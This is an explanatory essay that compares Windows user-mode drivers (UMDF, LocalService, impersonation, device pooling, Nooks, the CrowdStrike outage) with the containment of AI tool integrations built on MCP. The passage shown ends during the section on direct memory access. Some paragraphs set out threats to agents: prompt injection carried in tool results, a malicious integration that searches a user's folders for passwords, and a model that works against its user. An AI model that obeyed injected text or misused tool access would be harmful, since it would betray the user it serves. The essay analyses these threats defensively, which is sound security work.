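# Do limited privileges contain a faulty or malicious AI tool integration? The comparison with Windows user-mode drivers

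## Drivers, AI tool integrations and the argument from one to the other

A device driver is a program that lets an operating system work with hardware such as a printer, a webcam or a fingerprint reader. The hardware maker usually writes it, so Windows runs third-party code on behalf of every program that uses the device. An AI tool integration is also third-party code. It is offered as a plugin, connector, skill or tool server, and it lets an AI model do things beyond writing text, such as sending mail, querying a database or editing a file.

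Windows drivers normally used to run with full control of the machine. Microsoft has since moved many of them into ordinary processes with few rights, so that a faulty or malicious driver does less harm. Whether limiting rights would also contain a faulty or malicious AI tool integration depends on how drivers and integrations get their rights and what each can do with them.

### Kernel mode, user mode and accounts

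Microsoft's *Types of Windows Drivers* sorts drivers by whether they run in kernel mode or user mode. Kernel-mode drivers are usually layered. A higher driver takes data from an application, filters it and passes it to a lower one. User-mode drivers typically connect an application to kernel-mode drivers or another part of the operating system. In Windows Vista, for example, all printer drivers ran in user mode.

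The two modes are states of the processor. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describe roughly the smallest version that works. A register in the processor holds the start and length of the stretch of memory that the current program may use, and hardware checks every memory access against these values. A program that could rewrite the register could access any memory, so the processor also keeps a single "privileged state bit" and allows changes to the register only while that bit is on. Ordinary programs run with the bit off. They can turn it on only through an instruction that simultaneously hands control to a supervisor program at a fixed entry point, so they can request privileged operations but cannot carry them out themselves.

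Windows works the same way, with far more elaborate memory tables. Code in kernel mode can reach all memory and hardware, while a program in user mode can reach only its own memory and whatever else the kernel allows its account. Some processors also offer intermediate levels, and engineers picture the full set as concentric protection rings. The common x86 design has four rings, but Windows uses only two, as grimy86 notes in *Processor modes*.

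When someone opens an application, Windows creates a process for it. According to Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode*, the process gets a private address space (its own set of memory addresses) and a private table of handles (references to open files and other objects). In an example from Microsoft's *Virtual address spaces*, Notepad and a second program both use the address 7F7'93950000, and the computer maps it to a different page of physical memory for each. Neither program has an address that leads to the other's data, and if one crashes, the other keeps running.

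All kernel-mode code shares one address space, so drivers there are not isolated from each other or from the operating system. They can also access the memory of user programs, and Microsoft describes them as trusted by the operating system. A kernel-mode driver that writes to a wrong address may corrupt another driver's data or the system's own, and one that crashes also crashes Windows.

Private memory does not protect files, though. Every process runs under an account, and the kernel checks that account's rights when the process tries to open a document or change a setting. A text editor running in user mode under Alice's account can read, alter or delete any document that Alice can. Moving code out of the kernel therefore protects the machine, but it protects Alice's documents only if the process also has fewer rights than Alice, through a weaker account or a sandbox (an enforced limit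 on the files, network addresses and system calls that a process can use). For integrations, limiting these rights matters more than keeping code out of the kernel, because an agent's user mostly stands to lose documents, mail and online accounts.

### Least privilege and privilege separation

The underlying principle is least privilege, which means that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their eight design principles, first because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege, because fewer programs hold that privilege. They offered the principles as warnings, not as absolute rules.

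Privilege separation applies the rule inside a single system by dividing it into parts with different permissions, so that a failure in one part does not give control of the rest. (Saltzer and Schroeder use "separation of privilege" to mean a lock that needs two keys.) The standard example is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer over a network. The process that handled each connection used to keep superuser rights, which amount to control of the whole machine, for as long as the connection lasted, so one bug in the code that read network data could give an outsider that control.

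Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split that process in two. An unprivileged child reads everything that arrives from the network. It runs under an otherwise unused identity and sees an empty directory in place of the file system. A small privileged parent, the monitor, does the few things that need special rights, and only after checking that the child may request them at that stage of the login. For instance, when the server has to prove its identity, the child asks the monitor for a signature made with the server's private key but never receives the key itself.

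The split left about two thirds of the code running without privileges and added almost nothing to login times. Provos and colleagues reviewed known OpenSSH flaws and concluded that the separation would have kept attackers from taking over the system. One of these flaws was in a third-party compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. They also noted that an attacker who takes over a program still gains the privileges the program needs for its work. Once a user has logged in, the child holds all of that user's rights, including access to files. Attackers can also target the channel between child and monitor, so the monitor checks requests strictly and shuts down when it receives an invalid one.

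### From a request to a tool's result

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it repeatedly turns some of that text into actions and feeds back the results until the task is done. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines agentic computing as models acting on computer systems for a user by repeatedly calling tools. A tool is one function that the model can call, such as "send mail", and an integration supplies one or more tools. The host application runs the model's session, starts or contacts the integrations, and carries messages between the model and the integrations. The model's context is everything it reads in a session, including tool descriptions and results.

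Most of this traffic can now follow one standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Willison (2026) recalls in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* that Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. By July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The standard is still changing, and in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, lead maintainers Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) plan two releases a year. MCP's documents call an integration a "server", even when it runs on a laptop.

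*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. Suppose the forecast comes from a remote integration on a weather company's server, and a local integration, a program on the user's own computer, edits the spreadsheet.

The host application first gets a list of tools from each integration. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a definition of the tool's inputs. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the get_weather tool takes a location, described as a city name or zip code. The host application puts these entries into the model's context along with the user's request, the chat so far and any stored information that may help, such as where the user lives. It does all this with its own permissions, which on a personal computer are normally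 those of the user's account.

The model then returns a short piece of structured text containing a tool's name and inputs. The model has no account on the computer and cannot open a file or a connection. The host application reads the text and decides whether to carry out the call. Under MCP's recommendations, a person should always be able to deny a call, and the host application should show the inputs before sending them, but developers may build whatever interface they like.

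To get the forecast, the host application sends a web request with the tool's name and the location. Since the July 2026 revision, each request is independent of any session. The weather company's program receives the inputs but not the conversation, which stays with the host application by design, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) describes such a program as "an independent process". It runs on the company's machine with the company's permissions, so Windows on the user's computer has no control over it.

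An integration that fetches a public forecast may need no login, but a remote integration that works with the user's mail or documents does. The host application then sends it an access token, a credential that lets its holder act on an online account within stated limits, called scopes, until it expires. In the Agentic AI Foundation's description of a remote file store, a separate authorization server issues the token, and the integration checks that the token is valid and meant for it and enforces the scopes. So if the integration's provider also stores the data, the scopes limit what the host application and the model can do with the files, but not what the provider can do, because it already has them.

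The forecast comes back as text, such as a temperature and "partly cloudy". The host application appends it to the context and runs the model again. No account or token restricts what that text may contain, so it can include a prompt injection, which is text that the model treats as an instruction.

Next the model generates a call for rows in the spreadsheet, which goes to the local integration. Under the transport rules of the Model Context Protocol (2025), the host application launches the integration as a subprocess, writes messages to its standard input and reads the replies from its standard output. The call itself involves no web request and usually no token. If the integration needs credentials for another service, it takes them from its environment (settings passed to the process), according to the 2025 authorization rules that Glama reproduces. *Demystifying MCP (Model Context Protocol)*,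 by the security company Pynt, notes that the process typically has the same permissions as the application that launched it. An integration that needs one spreadsheet can then open every file the user can, unless somebody has set a tighter limit.

### A faulty integration, a malicious integration and the model

Suppose the user finds the spreadsheet ruined. The integration's author may have meant well but left a bug that wrote the rows into the wrong file. Or the integration may be malicious, because its author planned the damage or because someone else took over the author's account or server. But a malicious spreadsheet integration would more likely search the user's folders for passwords and send them to an attacker than ruin a table.

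Isolation works differently against faulty and malicious code. A bug affects whichever permission the code happens to be using, and it isn't designed to get around limits. Someone writing malicious code can study the limits beforehand and target the most valuable permission the code holds. If an outsider exploits a bug to run their own code, the integration counts as malicious from then on, even if its author was honest. Provos and colleagues assumed such an exploit in their analysis of OpenSSH, giving the attacker complete control of the unprivileged child process.

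The last possible cause is the model, which might have chosen the wrong file or, worse, worked against the user. The comparison with drivers assumes that the model tries to do what the user asked, although it can still make mistakes and others can still mislead it. Pirch and colleagues instead compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, the agent's runtime to the kernel, and tools to the system calls that the user must go through. Their analogy suits the question of how to protect a computer from a model. When the concern is a faulty or malicious integration, the integration corresponds to the driver, and the host application and operating system together correspond to Windows.

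### The argument in five premises

There is plenty of precedent for the general idea. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that operating system kernels, code editors and web browsers all load plugins or extensions from outside, and that the typical remedy is a further boundary around the new code, with permissions or a sandbox to limit its access. The argument from drivers to integrations is a particular case. Written out, it needs five premises:

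1. User mode limits what a bad driver can damage.
2. The same kind of limit can confine an integration's code.
3. The harm an integration can do runs only through permissions that the boundary controls.
4. Someone can state those permissions in advance and keep them small.
5. The integration cannot avoid the boundary.

If all five hold, limited privileges contain a faulty or malicious integration about as well as they contain a bad driver.

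Premise 1 is about Windows and can be tested against the record of driver failures and attacks. Premise 2 is about operating systems in general, and it is easiest to picture for a local integration, whose code runs on the user's own machine. A remote integration runs elsewhere, where the user's machine can't confine it. Some skills contain only written instructions for the model, so they have no code to confine.

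Integrations look least like drivers with respect to the third premise. A driver mostly returns data to programs that process it by fixed rules, whereas an integration returns text to a model whose next action depends partly on that text. This premise therefore needs testing against both wrong results and results that somebody wrote to mislead the model.

The phone app is the natural model for premise 4. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an app does a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs when the user installs it. The permissions an agent needs depend on the request. To comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, it needs write access to one comment box, and the next request may need something else. An integration is in between, because its tools are known beforehand but nobody can list all their uses.

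Premise 5 restates what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation, the requirement that the system check every access to every object. It matters mainly against malicious integrations, because a bug does not deliberately search for unchecked access. One unchecked network connection, or an update that replaces the code after the user has approved it, would make the premise false.

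## How Windows runs a driver in user mode

The User-Mode Driver Framework (UMDF) is Microsoft's system for running device drivers in user mode. Windows loads the driver into an ordinary process called the driver host (Wudfhost.exe). A Microsoft component called the reflector runs in the kernel, passes requests between applications and the driver, and checks that the driver responds in time. A background service, the driver manager, starts and tracks the host processes.

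### One read request from start to finish

O'Reilly's *UMDF Infrastructure* explains that Windows can address a request only to a device object, a data structure in kernel memory, which a user-mode driver cannot reach. Windows therefore needs the reflector to supply a device object on the driver's behalf and forward the request to the driver as a message.

Suppose Alice plugs in a USB temperature sensor whose maker has written a UMDF driver. Windows first builds the kernel-mode stack, the series of drivers that handle the device's requests in turn, with the reflector at the top. The reflector then notifies the driver manager, which launches a host process and gives it the information it needs to load the maker's driver. If a device needs several UMDF drivers, Microsoft requires them all to run in the same host process.

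Each computer has one driver manager, which starts when someone installs the first UMDF device and keeps running from then on. *Protocol for Communication with a User-Mode Device Driver* (Dai, Sankaranarayan and Patrick, 2009), a Microsoft patent filed in 2005, describes some precautions against impostors. Only components running under the system's own account can connect to the driver manager. When the reflector connects to a host process, it can check that the driver manager started that process. The driver manager tells a host process to exit when devices no longer need it, and kills it if it does not exit in time.

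Now a weather program asks for the temperature. Microsoft's *Architecture of UMDF* gives the route in outline, and Dai and colleagues add details of the original design, which later versions may have changed:

1. The program calls ReadFileEx, a standard Windows function for reading files and devices. Windows makes its usual security checks and checks the inputs.
2. The kernel records the call in an I/O request packet and hands the packet to the top of the sensor's kernel-mode stack, where the reflector receives it.
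3. The reflector writes a corresponding message and posts it to the host process. It marks the original request as pending, so the program can do other work in the meantime.
4. The host process wraps the message in a request packet of its own and places it in the driver's queue until the driver is ready.
5. The driver handles the request. If it has a recent reading in memory, it can answer straight away. Otherwise it sends a request back to the reflector, which passes it down to the kernel-mode drivers that operate the USB port.
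6. The sensor's raw data comes back up to the driver, which converts it into a temperature and completes the program's request.
7. The host process notifies the reflector, and the reflector notifies the program.

The reflector thus receives requests from both applications and the driver. In the patent's design, it tells them apart by keeping two device objects for each device, one for each source. The design can also use a separate channel for cancellations, so a cancellation does not have to wait behind the request it is meant to stop.

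Microsoft says this messaging somewhat increases delays and processor use, but that the main limit on speed for the types of devices UMDF supports is the connection to the device.

The reflector handles requests that concern the device. But the driver is also a program, so it can call the kernel to open a file or a network connection without involving the reflector. Whether the kernel allows this depends on the account that the host process runs under.

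### The LocalService account

The host process usually runs under LocalService, an account built into Windows for background services. If the sensor's driver tries to open Alice's tax return, the kernel checks whether LocalService, rather than Alice, may read the file. Private documents can normally be read only by their owner, the administrators and the system itself, so the kernel refuses. A local integration running under Alice's account could open the file.

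Microsoft's *LocalService Account* describes the account as having "minimum privileges on the local computer". The account has its own section of the registry, the Windows settings database, so a driver that looks up the "current user" settings finds LocalService's rather than Alice's, which are stored elsewhere. On a network, LocalService presents anonymous credentials, so a shared folder that requires a login will reject the driver. But anonymous credentials alone do not stop a malicious driver from sending data to a server that accepts anyone.

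The LocalService account still has some access. Microsoft's *Advantages of Writing UMDF Drivers* describes drivers as having "limited access to a user's data or to system files", and LocalService can open any file that is open to every account on the computer. The driver also receives whatever its device produces, so a malicious webcam driver could see every frame the camera records even if it couldn't open any of Alice's documents.

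UMDF drivers share the LocalService account with many Windows services. When a driver needs to use another device, giving the whole account access to that device would let those services use it too. Since Windows 8, UMDF drivers have therefore had a security identifier, a label that Windows can check when it decides on access. Microsoft's *Controlling Device Access* explains that a device can allow access to this identifier and still refuse other requests from LocalService. All UMDF drivers have the same identifier, though, so Windows cannot use it to tell one maker's driver from another's.

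### Permissions in the installation file

A driver comes with an installation file, called an INF file, in which its maker declares what the driver needs. Microsoft's *Specifying WDF Directives in INF Files* lists the settings for UMDF drivers. Four of them largely determine how well Windows isolates the driver:

| Setting | Default | Effect of the default | What the default favours |
|---|---|---|---|
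| Direct hardware access (UmdfDirectHardwareAccess) | Rejected | The driver cannot use device registers, ports or interrupts directly | Safety |
| Requests from kernel-mode clients (UmdfKernelModeClientPolicy) | Rejected | Kernel-mode drivers cannot send requests to the driver | Safety |
| Impersonation level (UmdfImpersonationLevel) | Identification | The driver can learn who its client is but cannot act with the client's rights | Safety |
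| Process sharing (UmdfHostProcessSharing) | Enabled | The driver can share a host process with drivers for other devices | Lower memory use |

A maker who leaves the first three settings alone gets a driver with few permissions. The temperature sensor's driver needs no extra permissions, because Microsoft's USB drivers operate the port. The driver for a chip wired directly to the computer's circuit board may need direct access to the chip's registers, the small storage cells through which software controls a device. By default, the driver reaches them through a system call, so each access goes through the kernel. The maker can instead have the registers mapped into the host process's memory, which avoids those calls.

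Some smaller settings are similarly cautious. For example, the framework by default rejects requests that do not belong to a file or device handle that the driver has seen an application open.

The maker thus declares the driver's permissions in advance, as premise 4 requires, and the framework enforces them. Even if the sensor's driver has a bug, it cannot use hardware access that the maker did not request in the file.

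These defaults protect less against a malicious maker, who writes both the driver and its installation file and can therefore request direct hardware access. Windows separately checks who may supply drivers, through driver signing. Of the four settings, only impersonation also needs the consent of the application that uses the device.

### Crashes, timeouts and restarts

If the sensor's driver crashes, only its host process terminates. According to Microsoft's *How UMDF Handles Driver Failures*, the reflector tracks the driver's unfinished requests and completes each one with an error code meaning that the driver's process has terminated, so the weather program does not wait forever. Windows also records the failure in its event log, along with the number of restarts remaining.

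Windows then takes down the device's stack and builds a new one, but only after every application has closed its handles to the old stack. A program that ignores the error can therefore keep the sensor out of use. If the driver manager disables the device instead of restarting it, Windows' Device Manager shows a yellow exclamation mark next to the device.

A driver can also hang, or stop responding without crashing. UMDF detects this with a timer. According to Microsoft's *Host Process Timeouts in UMDF*, the timer starts when the reflector sends the host process a critical request, and it runs for 60 seconds by default. Critical requests include those to add or remove a device, change its power state or cancel an earlier request. The reflector extends the period as long as the driver keeps making progress. If the time runs out, the reflector generates an error report, terminates the host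 process and tries to restart the device. Microsoft says expired timeouts are the most common reason the reflector terminates a host process.

Microsoft's examples of critical requests don't include ordinary reads, so a driver that ignores the weather program's request may go unnoticed for longer than a minute. But if the program cancels the request, the timer starts.

Restarting is more complicated when devices share a host process, an arrangement that Microsoft calls device pooling. Microsoft's *Using Device Pooling in UMDF Drivers* sets out the rules for drivers built with UMDF 1.11 or 2.0 on Windows 8 or later. Suppose the temperature sensor is in a pool with a smart card reader and a light sensor:

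- When the temperature sensor fails for the first time, the framework terminates the shared process and tries to restart all three devices. The card reader stops working for a moment although nothing was wrong with its driver.
- If the temperature sensor fails again while it is in the pool, the framework creates a separate host process for it.
- If it fails there too, the framework tries to restart it up to five times. Once thirty minutes have passed since the last failure, the framework sets the error count back to one.
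- After a reboot, the framework pools the devices again, except any that failed while running in a separate process.

These rules work well for ordinary bugs. A rare crash interrupts the user only briefly, and Windows moves a driver that keeps crashing into its own process, where it no longer disrupts other devices. The rules do little against a malicious driver, because it need not crash, and restarting it only loads the same malicious code again.

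Pooling also weakens isolation. Microsoft states that drivers in the same process share an address space and "are not isolated from each other". A stray write by the temperature sensor's driver can damage the card reader's data, and the card reader's driver may then crash instead. A malicious driver for the temperature sensor could read whatever the card reader's driver held in memory.

UMDF versions up to 1.9 gave every device stack its own host process. Microsoft names reduced memory use as the main benefit of sharing processes instead. The card reader's maker can still disable process sharing for that device, which protects it from every other driver in the pool, even if their makers took no precautions. Some drivers have to opt out because they use direct I/O, a method of exchanging data with applications that does not work in a pool.

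### Borrowing the application's rights

LocalService occasionally has too few rights for a legitimate task. In an example in Microsoft's *Handling Client Impersonation in UMDF Drivers*, a driver has to load firmware, the software that runs inside a device, from a file that an application provides. Anyone who could change this file could take control of the device, so its access list blocks unauthorized users, but it also blocks the driver.

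The framework's solution is impersonation, in which the driver temporarily acts with the rights of the application that sent the request. Both sides must allow this beforehand. The driver's installation file sets the highest level of impersonation the driver may ever use, and the application sets its own limit when it opens the device. NtDoc's *SECURITY_IMPERSONATION_LEVEL* explains the four levels. At Anonymous, the driver cannot identify the application. At Identification, it can learn the application's identity and privileges. At Impersonation, it can act as the application on the local computer, and at Delegation, it can also do so on remote computers.

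To open the firmware file, the driver asks the framework for a certain level and names one of its own functions, a callback, to do the work. The request fails if the level exceeds what either the installation file or the application allows. Otherwise the framework switches to the application's rights and immediately runs the callback. The rights end when the callback finishes, and the driver's original call returns only after that. The framework also blocks the callback from calling the framework's object methods, so that it cannot expose the borrowed rights to other callbacks or drivers.

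Impersonation works only for requests such as reads and writes. A driver cannot use it when Windows notifies the driver that someone has unplugged the device.

Microsoft points out that a driver needs impersonation to open a protected file but not to read or write it afterwards, so the driver can keep using a handle it opened during the callback after impersonation ends. The framework checks the level of impersonation, not which file the driver opens. Microsoft instructs driver authors to do only what is necessary inside the callback, and an honest author will open only the firmware file, but a malicious driver could try to open any file that the application's user can.

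Microsoft advises avoiding impersonation if possible. In the firmware example, the application can open the file itself and send the contents to the driver through ordinary requests, so the driver never gains the right to open Alice's files. If a driver does need impersonation, Microsoft recommends using the lowest level that works and keeping the callback very small.

Designers of integrations have the same alternative. If an integration translates documents, the host application could send it the text of one document instead of giving it permission to read the whole folder.

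### Checking what the driver returns

A UMDF driver can receive requests from applications and, if its installation file allows it, from kernel-mode drivers. A kernel-mode driver that sends a request then depends on a response from a component with far fewer rights. If it uses a malformed response without checking it and writes to the wrong place in memory as a result, it can crash Windows, because it runs in the kernel even though the UMDF driver runs only in its own process.

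Microsoft's *Supporting Kernel-Mode Clients in UMDF Drivers* therefore requires the kernel-mode client to validate any output data it receives from a user-mode driver. The framework does little of this validation. When a driver completes a request, it usually reports how many bytes it transferred. The framework checks this number only for output buffers in requests that use buffered I/O, a method in which Windows copies the data through an intermediate buffer.

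Suppose a kernel-mode client provides a 64-byte buffer and the sensor's driver reports that it has returned 4,096 bytes. The framework catches this error with buffered I/O but not with direct I/O, where a client that relied on the reported number would read far past the end of its buffer. The client can prevent this by comparing the number with the buffer's size before using it.

Microsoft also restricts what the client may send. For instance, the client's buffers must not contain pointers to further data, because the user-mode driver cannot access the memory they point to.

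Display drivers don't use UMDF, but they also have a user-mode part and a kernel-mode part, and the kernel-mode part must similarly check the data it receives. Microsoft's *Validating Private Data Sent from User Mode to Kernel Mode* warns that invalid data from the user-mode part can make the kernel-mode part crash, hang or corrupt memory. The one exception it allows is for instructions that cause the graphics processor to hang, which the kernel-mode part may pass on because Windows can detect the hang and reset the hardware.

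This validation protects the client from malformed data, but it cannot establish that the data is true. If the sensor's driver reports 15 degrees in a room at 25, the reading passes every check because it has the right length and a plausible value. The driver has also used only the permissions it needs for its job. A weather program will display the wrong temperature. A program that used the reading to control a heater could cause worse damage, and neither LocalService nor the reflector would prevent it. Integrations raise the same difficulty for premise 3.

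### What UMDF drivers cannot do

Microsoft now recommends UMDF as the first choice for any driver that does not need a feature reserved for the kernel. Microsoft's *Comparing UMDF 2 Functionality to KMDF* lists these features (KMDF is the corresponding framework for kernel-mode drivers). The most important is direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write the computer's main memory without going through the processor. The driver tells the device which addresses to use, and the processor's memory checks do not cover the device's access. A driver that controls DMA could therefore get around the limits of its own process unless other hardware restricted the device.

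A UMDF driver also cannot do bus enumeration, which means finding the devices attached to a connection such as USB and reporting them to Windows. It cannot access the kernel's own request packets, and it has only limited support for switching individual parts of a device to lower power. Microsoft's list also includes a few specialized features, such as internal control requests that drivers send to each other.

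File system drivers, print drivers and drivers for full display devices cannot use UMDF either. They do not all run entirely in the kernel, though, since Vista's user-mode printer drivers used a different system.

The range of possible UMDF drivers has grown. InformIT's *Programming Approach for UMDF Windows 7 Device Drivers* gives examples such as portable storage devices and media players, connected by USB or over a network. UMDF drivers have since become able to handle hardware interrupts, if their installation file requests it. Since Windows 11 version 24H2, developers have also been able to write network adapter drivers in user mode. These drivers must let Windows allocate the buffers for network data, and Microsoft notes that DMA "is not yet available in user-mode". Microsoft lists no change to UMDF among the driver updates for version 26H1, whose development kit came out in May 2026.

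If a device needs one of the reserved features, its maker can sometimes split the driver, keeping a small part in the kernel and moving the rest to user mode. The kernel-mode part becomes a client of the user-mode part and has to validate the responses it receives. Microsoft says makers will rarely need to split a driver now that UMDF supports most of what kernel-mode drivers can do.

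## What moving drivers to user mode has and has not prevented

Premise 1, that user mode limits the damage a bad driver can do, has good support for crashes. There is much less evidence about malicious drivers, so the argument for them depends mostly on how Windows works.

### Drivers and Windows crashes

When kernel-mode code makes an error that Windows cannot safely recover from, Windows halts the whole machine and shows a blue screen, an event Microsoft calls a stop error. Villinger (2020), in *75% of your PC crashes are caused by drivers. Here's why!*, quotes Microsoft as attributing 70 percent of stop errors to third-party driver code, 10 percent to hardware problems and 5 percent to its own code. The other 15 percent had no known cause because the memory was too corrupted to analyse.

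Villinger published these figures in January 2020, before Windows 11 was released. *Improving the Reliability of Commodity Operating Systems* (Swift, Bershad and Levy, 2003) gives a higher figure, attributing 85 percent of recently reported Windows XP failures to drivers, citing a Microsoft vice president. The paper also cites a finding that coding errors were seven times as frequent in Linux device drivers as in the rest of the Linux kernel. Drivers are prone to errors partly because many driver developers know the kernel far less well than the people who built it. There are also too many drivers to test in every combination. Windows XP desktops had over 35,000, in more than 120,000 versions.

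The software analyst Chappell attributes "a good proportion" of stop errors to mistakes in Microsoft's own drivers and kernel, especially in new features. That is hard to reconcile with a share of 5 percent.

Even if the 70 percent figure is right, it measures only the harm from third-party code that is still in the kernel. When a UMDF driver crashes, it normally takes down only its host process, so the crash causes no stop error and isn't counted. To find out how many crashes isolation prevents, researchers would have to run the same faulty driver with and without isolation.

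### The Nooks experiments

Swift and colleagues built Nooks, a system that isolates drivers on Linux. Unlike UMDF, it keeps the drivers in kernel mode. Each driver gets its own protection domain, where it can read the kernel's memory but write only to its own.

A driver and the kernel normally call each other's functions directly. Nooks places a small piece of code, called a wrapper, between them. The wrapper checks that the memory addresses in the call are valid, gives the driver a copy of any kernel data it may change, and copies the changes back afterwards. Nooks also records which kernel resources each driver is using, so after a failure it can release them, unload the driver and restart it.

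To test Nooks, Swift and colleagues used a program that altered single instructions to imitate common programming mistakes, such as forgetting to initialise a variable. In each trial, they put five random errors into one component and then used it, for example by playing a music file. They ran 400 trials on each of five components: a sound card driver, two network drivers, a file system and a web server that ran inside the kernel. They then repeated all 2,000 trials with the same errors and Nooks switched on.

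Linux crashed in 317 trials without Nooks's isolation and in 4 with it, a 99 percent reduction. Nooks also recovered from every bug the researchers inserted by hand.

Nooks did less well when an error broke the component but left Linux running, reducing such failures from 512 to 212. It restarts a driver when the processor or a wrapper detects a violation, but a network driver can stop sending packets without committing one. Swift and colleagues give the example of a driver that keeps running but returns a packet one byte short, which Nooks does not try to detect.

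Restarting also failed to undo damage. After 90 percent of the file system's recoveries, files or folders on the disk were lost or corrupt. The share fell to 10 percent when Nooks saved the data waiting in memory before restarting the file system. An integration that edits documents is similar, because its mistakes remain after a restart.

Isolation also took time, because every call between a component and the kernel had to cross the boundary:

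| Task | Isolated component | Crossings per second | Speed relative to Linux without Nooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing music | Sound card driver | 150 | 100% |
| Receiving network data | Network driver | 8,923 | 92% |
| Sending network data | Network driver | 60,352 | 91% |
| Unpacking and compiling Linux | File system | 22,653 | 78% |
| Serving a simple web page | Web server in the kernel | 61,183 | 44% |

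Sending data over the network stayed nearly as fast only because the processor, whose load rose from 21 to 39 percent, had spare capacity. The web server was already using nearly all of the processor, so the extra work cut its output from over 15,000 pages a second to about 6,000.

Much of the slowdown came from the hardware of the time. A processor keeps a small cache of recent address translations, and the Pentium 4 in the test emptied it at every crossing. In the compiling task, the time spent in the kernel rose from about 30 seconds to about 165, and refilling this cache took 127 of them. Swift and colleagues pointed out that some other processors label the cache entries by domain, which would reduce the slowdown.

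The group at the University of Washington later added "shadow drivers", which restore a failed driver while hiding the failure from applications. With UMDF, by contrast, applications receive an error and have to close their handles before the device comes back.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed over 8.5 million Windows machines worldwide, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack. Its sensor, installed on each computer, includes a driver called CSagent. CSagent ran in kernel mode with the same privileges as a device driver, although it doesn't operate a device.

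CrowdStrike can change what the sensor looks for by sending it new data, without replacing the program. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the two: the sensor expected 20 input fields and the update provided 21. The Hacker News (2024) quotes the company's account of what followed:

1. The update contained a new detection rule that compared something with the 21st input value.
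2. Windows next notified the sensor of communication between processes, and the sensor applied the rule.
3. The sensor had only 20 values in memory, so it read past the end of the list.
4. The system crashed.

Microsoft's *Windows security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) traces the bad read to CSagent. The read stopped the whole machine because CSagent runs in kernel mode. When a kernel-mode driver reads an invalid address, Windows cannot determine what else the driver has corrupted, so it halts before the damage can spread to stored data.

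Ten days later, about 99 percent of the usual number of sensors were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The company corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that an attacker could not have used the bug to gain privileges or run code. So the outage came purely from a fault in a product that customers had good reason to trust.

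If the sensor had applied its rules in user mode, the same read would have crashed only one process. That process would have crashed again after a restart, because it would have loaded the same rule. The computers would have kept working, but with weaker protection until CrowdStrike sent a corrected file.

### Moving more code out of the kernel

Security products run in the kernel because they need to see what other programs are doing and stop them in time. Moving these products to user mode requires Windows to give them the same information and control there. Microsoft talked with security companies and American and European officials in September 2024 about making Windows more resilient, according to its *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024). A Microsoft vice president describes an early version of the resulting system as "more of a minimum viable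 product" in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*.

The finished version, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) describes a design that divides the work much as UMDF does. Windows collects events inside the operating system and passes them to the security product, which runs in user mode and can have Windows block an action. The first release covers activity in areas such as files, processes, the registry and the Object Manager, the part of the kernel that tracks shared resources.

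Security companies have only begun to adopt it:

| Planned availability | Products |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | Bitdefender Antivirus Free, Sophos Endpoint |
| First quarter of 2027 | CrowdStrike Falcon, ESET Endpoint Protection (February), Microsoft Defender (preview) |
| First half of 2027 | SentinelOne Singularity, Trellix EDRF, TrendAI Vision One |

It is therefore too early for data on how many crashes the platform prevents. A vendor can also adopt the platform and still run code in the kernel. CrowdStrike's technology chief says it will "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already provides. Falcon will therefore still have kernel code, and a bug in that code could still crash the machine.

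A security product can also do serious damage from user mode, because its job includes blocking things. If a faulty rule blocked a file that Windows needs at startup, the computer might not start, even if the product had no kernel code and used only its intended permissions. Windows includes recovery mechanisms for products or rules that cause problems during startup.

In May 2026, Microsoft announced a Driver Quality Initiative for drivers that operate devices. One aim, according to Microsoft's *Raising the bar together* (2026), is to move third-party drivers out of kernel mode. Some will move to user mode, and Microsoft will replace others with its own class drivers, each of which serves a whole category of devices from many makers. A class driver removes the third party's code, whereas UMDF confines it to user mode, so if Windows crashes less in a few years, it may be hard to tell which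 change was responsible.

Claessens (2026) reports in *Windows 11* that a faulty Wi-Fi driver can still crash all of Windows, and that Microsoft plans to isolate these drivers from the kernel in 2027. According to WinFuture's *WLAN, Kameras & Co* (2026), Microsoft presented the plan at its Ignite conference in November 2026, with camera drivers to follow in 2028. UMDF already supports some cameras, along with keyboards, mice, microphones, fingerprint readers and USB network adapters. Microsoft wants the new drivers to be as fast as the ones they replace. The Nooks measurements suggest this will be harder for Wi-Fi than for a keyboard.

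Graphics drivers will stay in the kernel for speed. Microsoft plans compiler options that isolate these drivers from the rest of the kernel, an approach closer to Nooks than to UMDF.

### Direct memory access

Many of the devices next in line for user-mode drivers, including Wi-Fi chips, use the computer's internal PCI connections. Devices on these connections commonly read and write memory directly, which is called direct memory access (DMA), and the processor's memory checks do not cover it. A Wi-Fi driver, for instance, gives the chip the address of a buffer, and the chip writes incoming packets there. If a bug makes the driver give an address in the kernel's memory instead, the next packet overwrites part of the kernel.

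Preventing this takes a second hardware check, which an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) performs between the device and memory. The kernel gives the IOMMU a table of the memory pages each device may use, and the IOMMU blocks access to all others. The kernel has to control this table, because a driver that could edit it could give its device access to all of memory.

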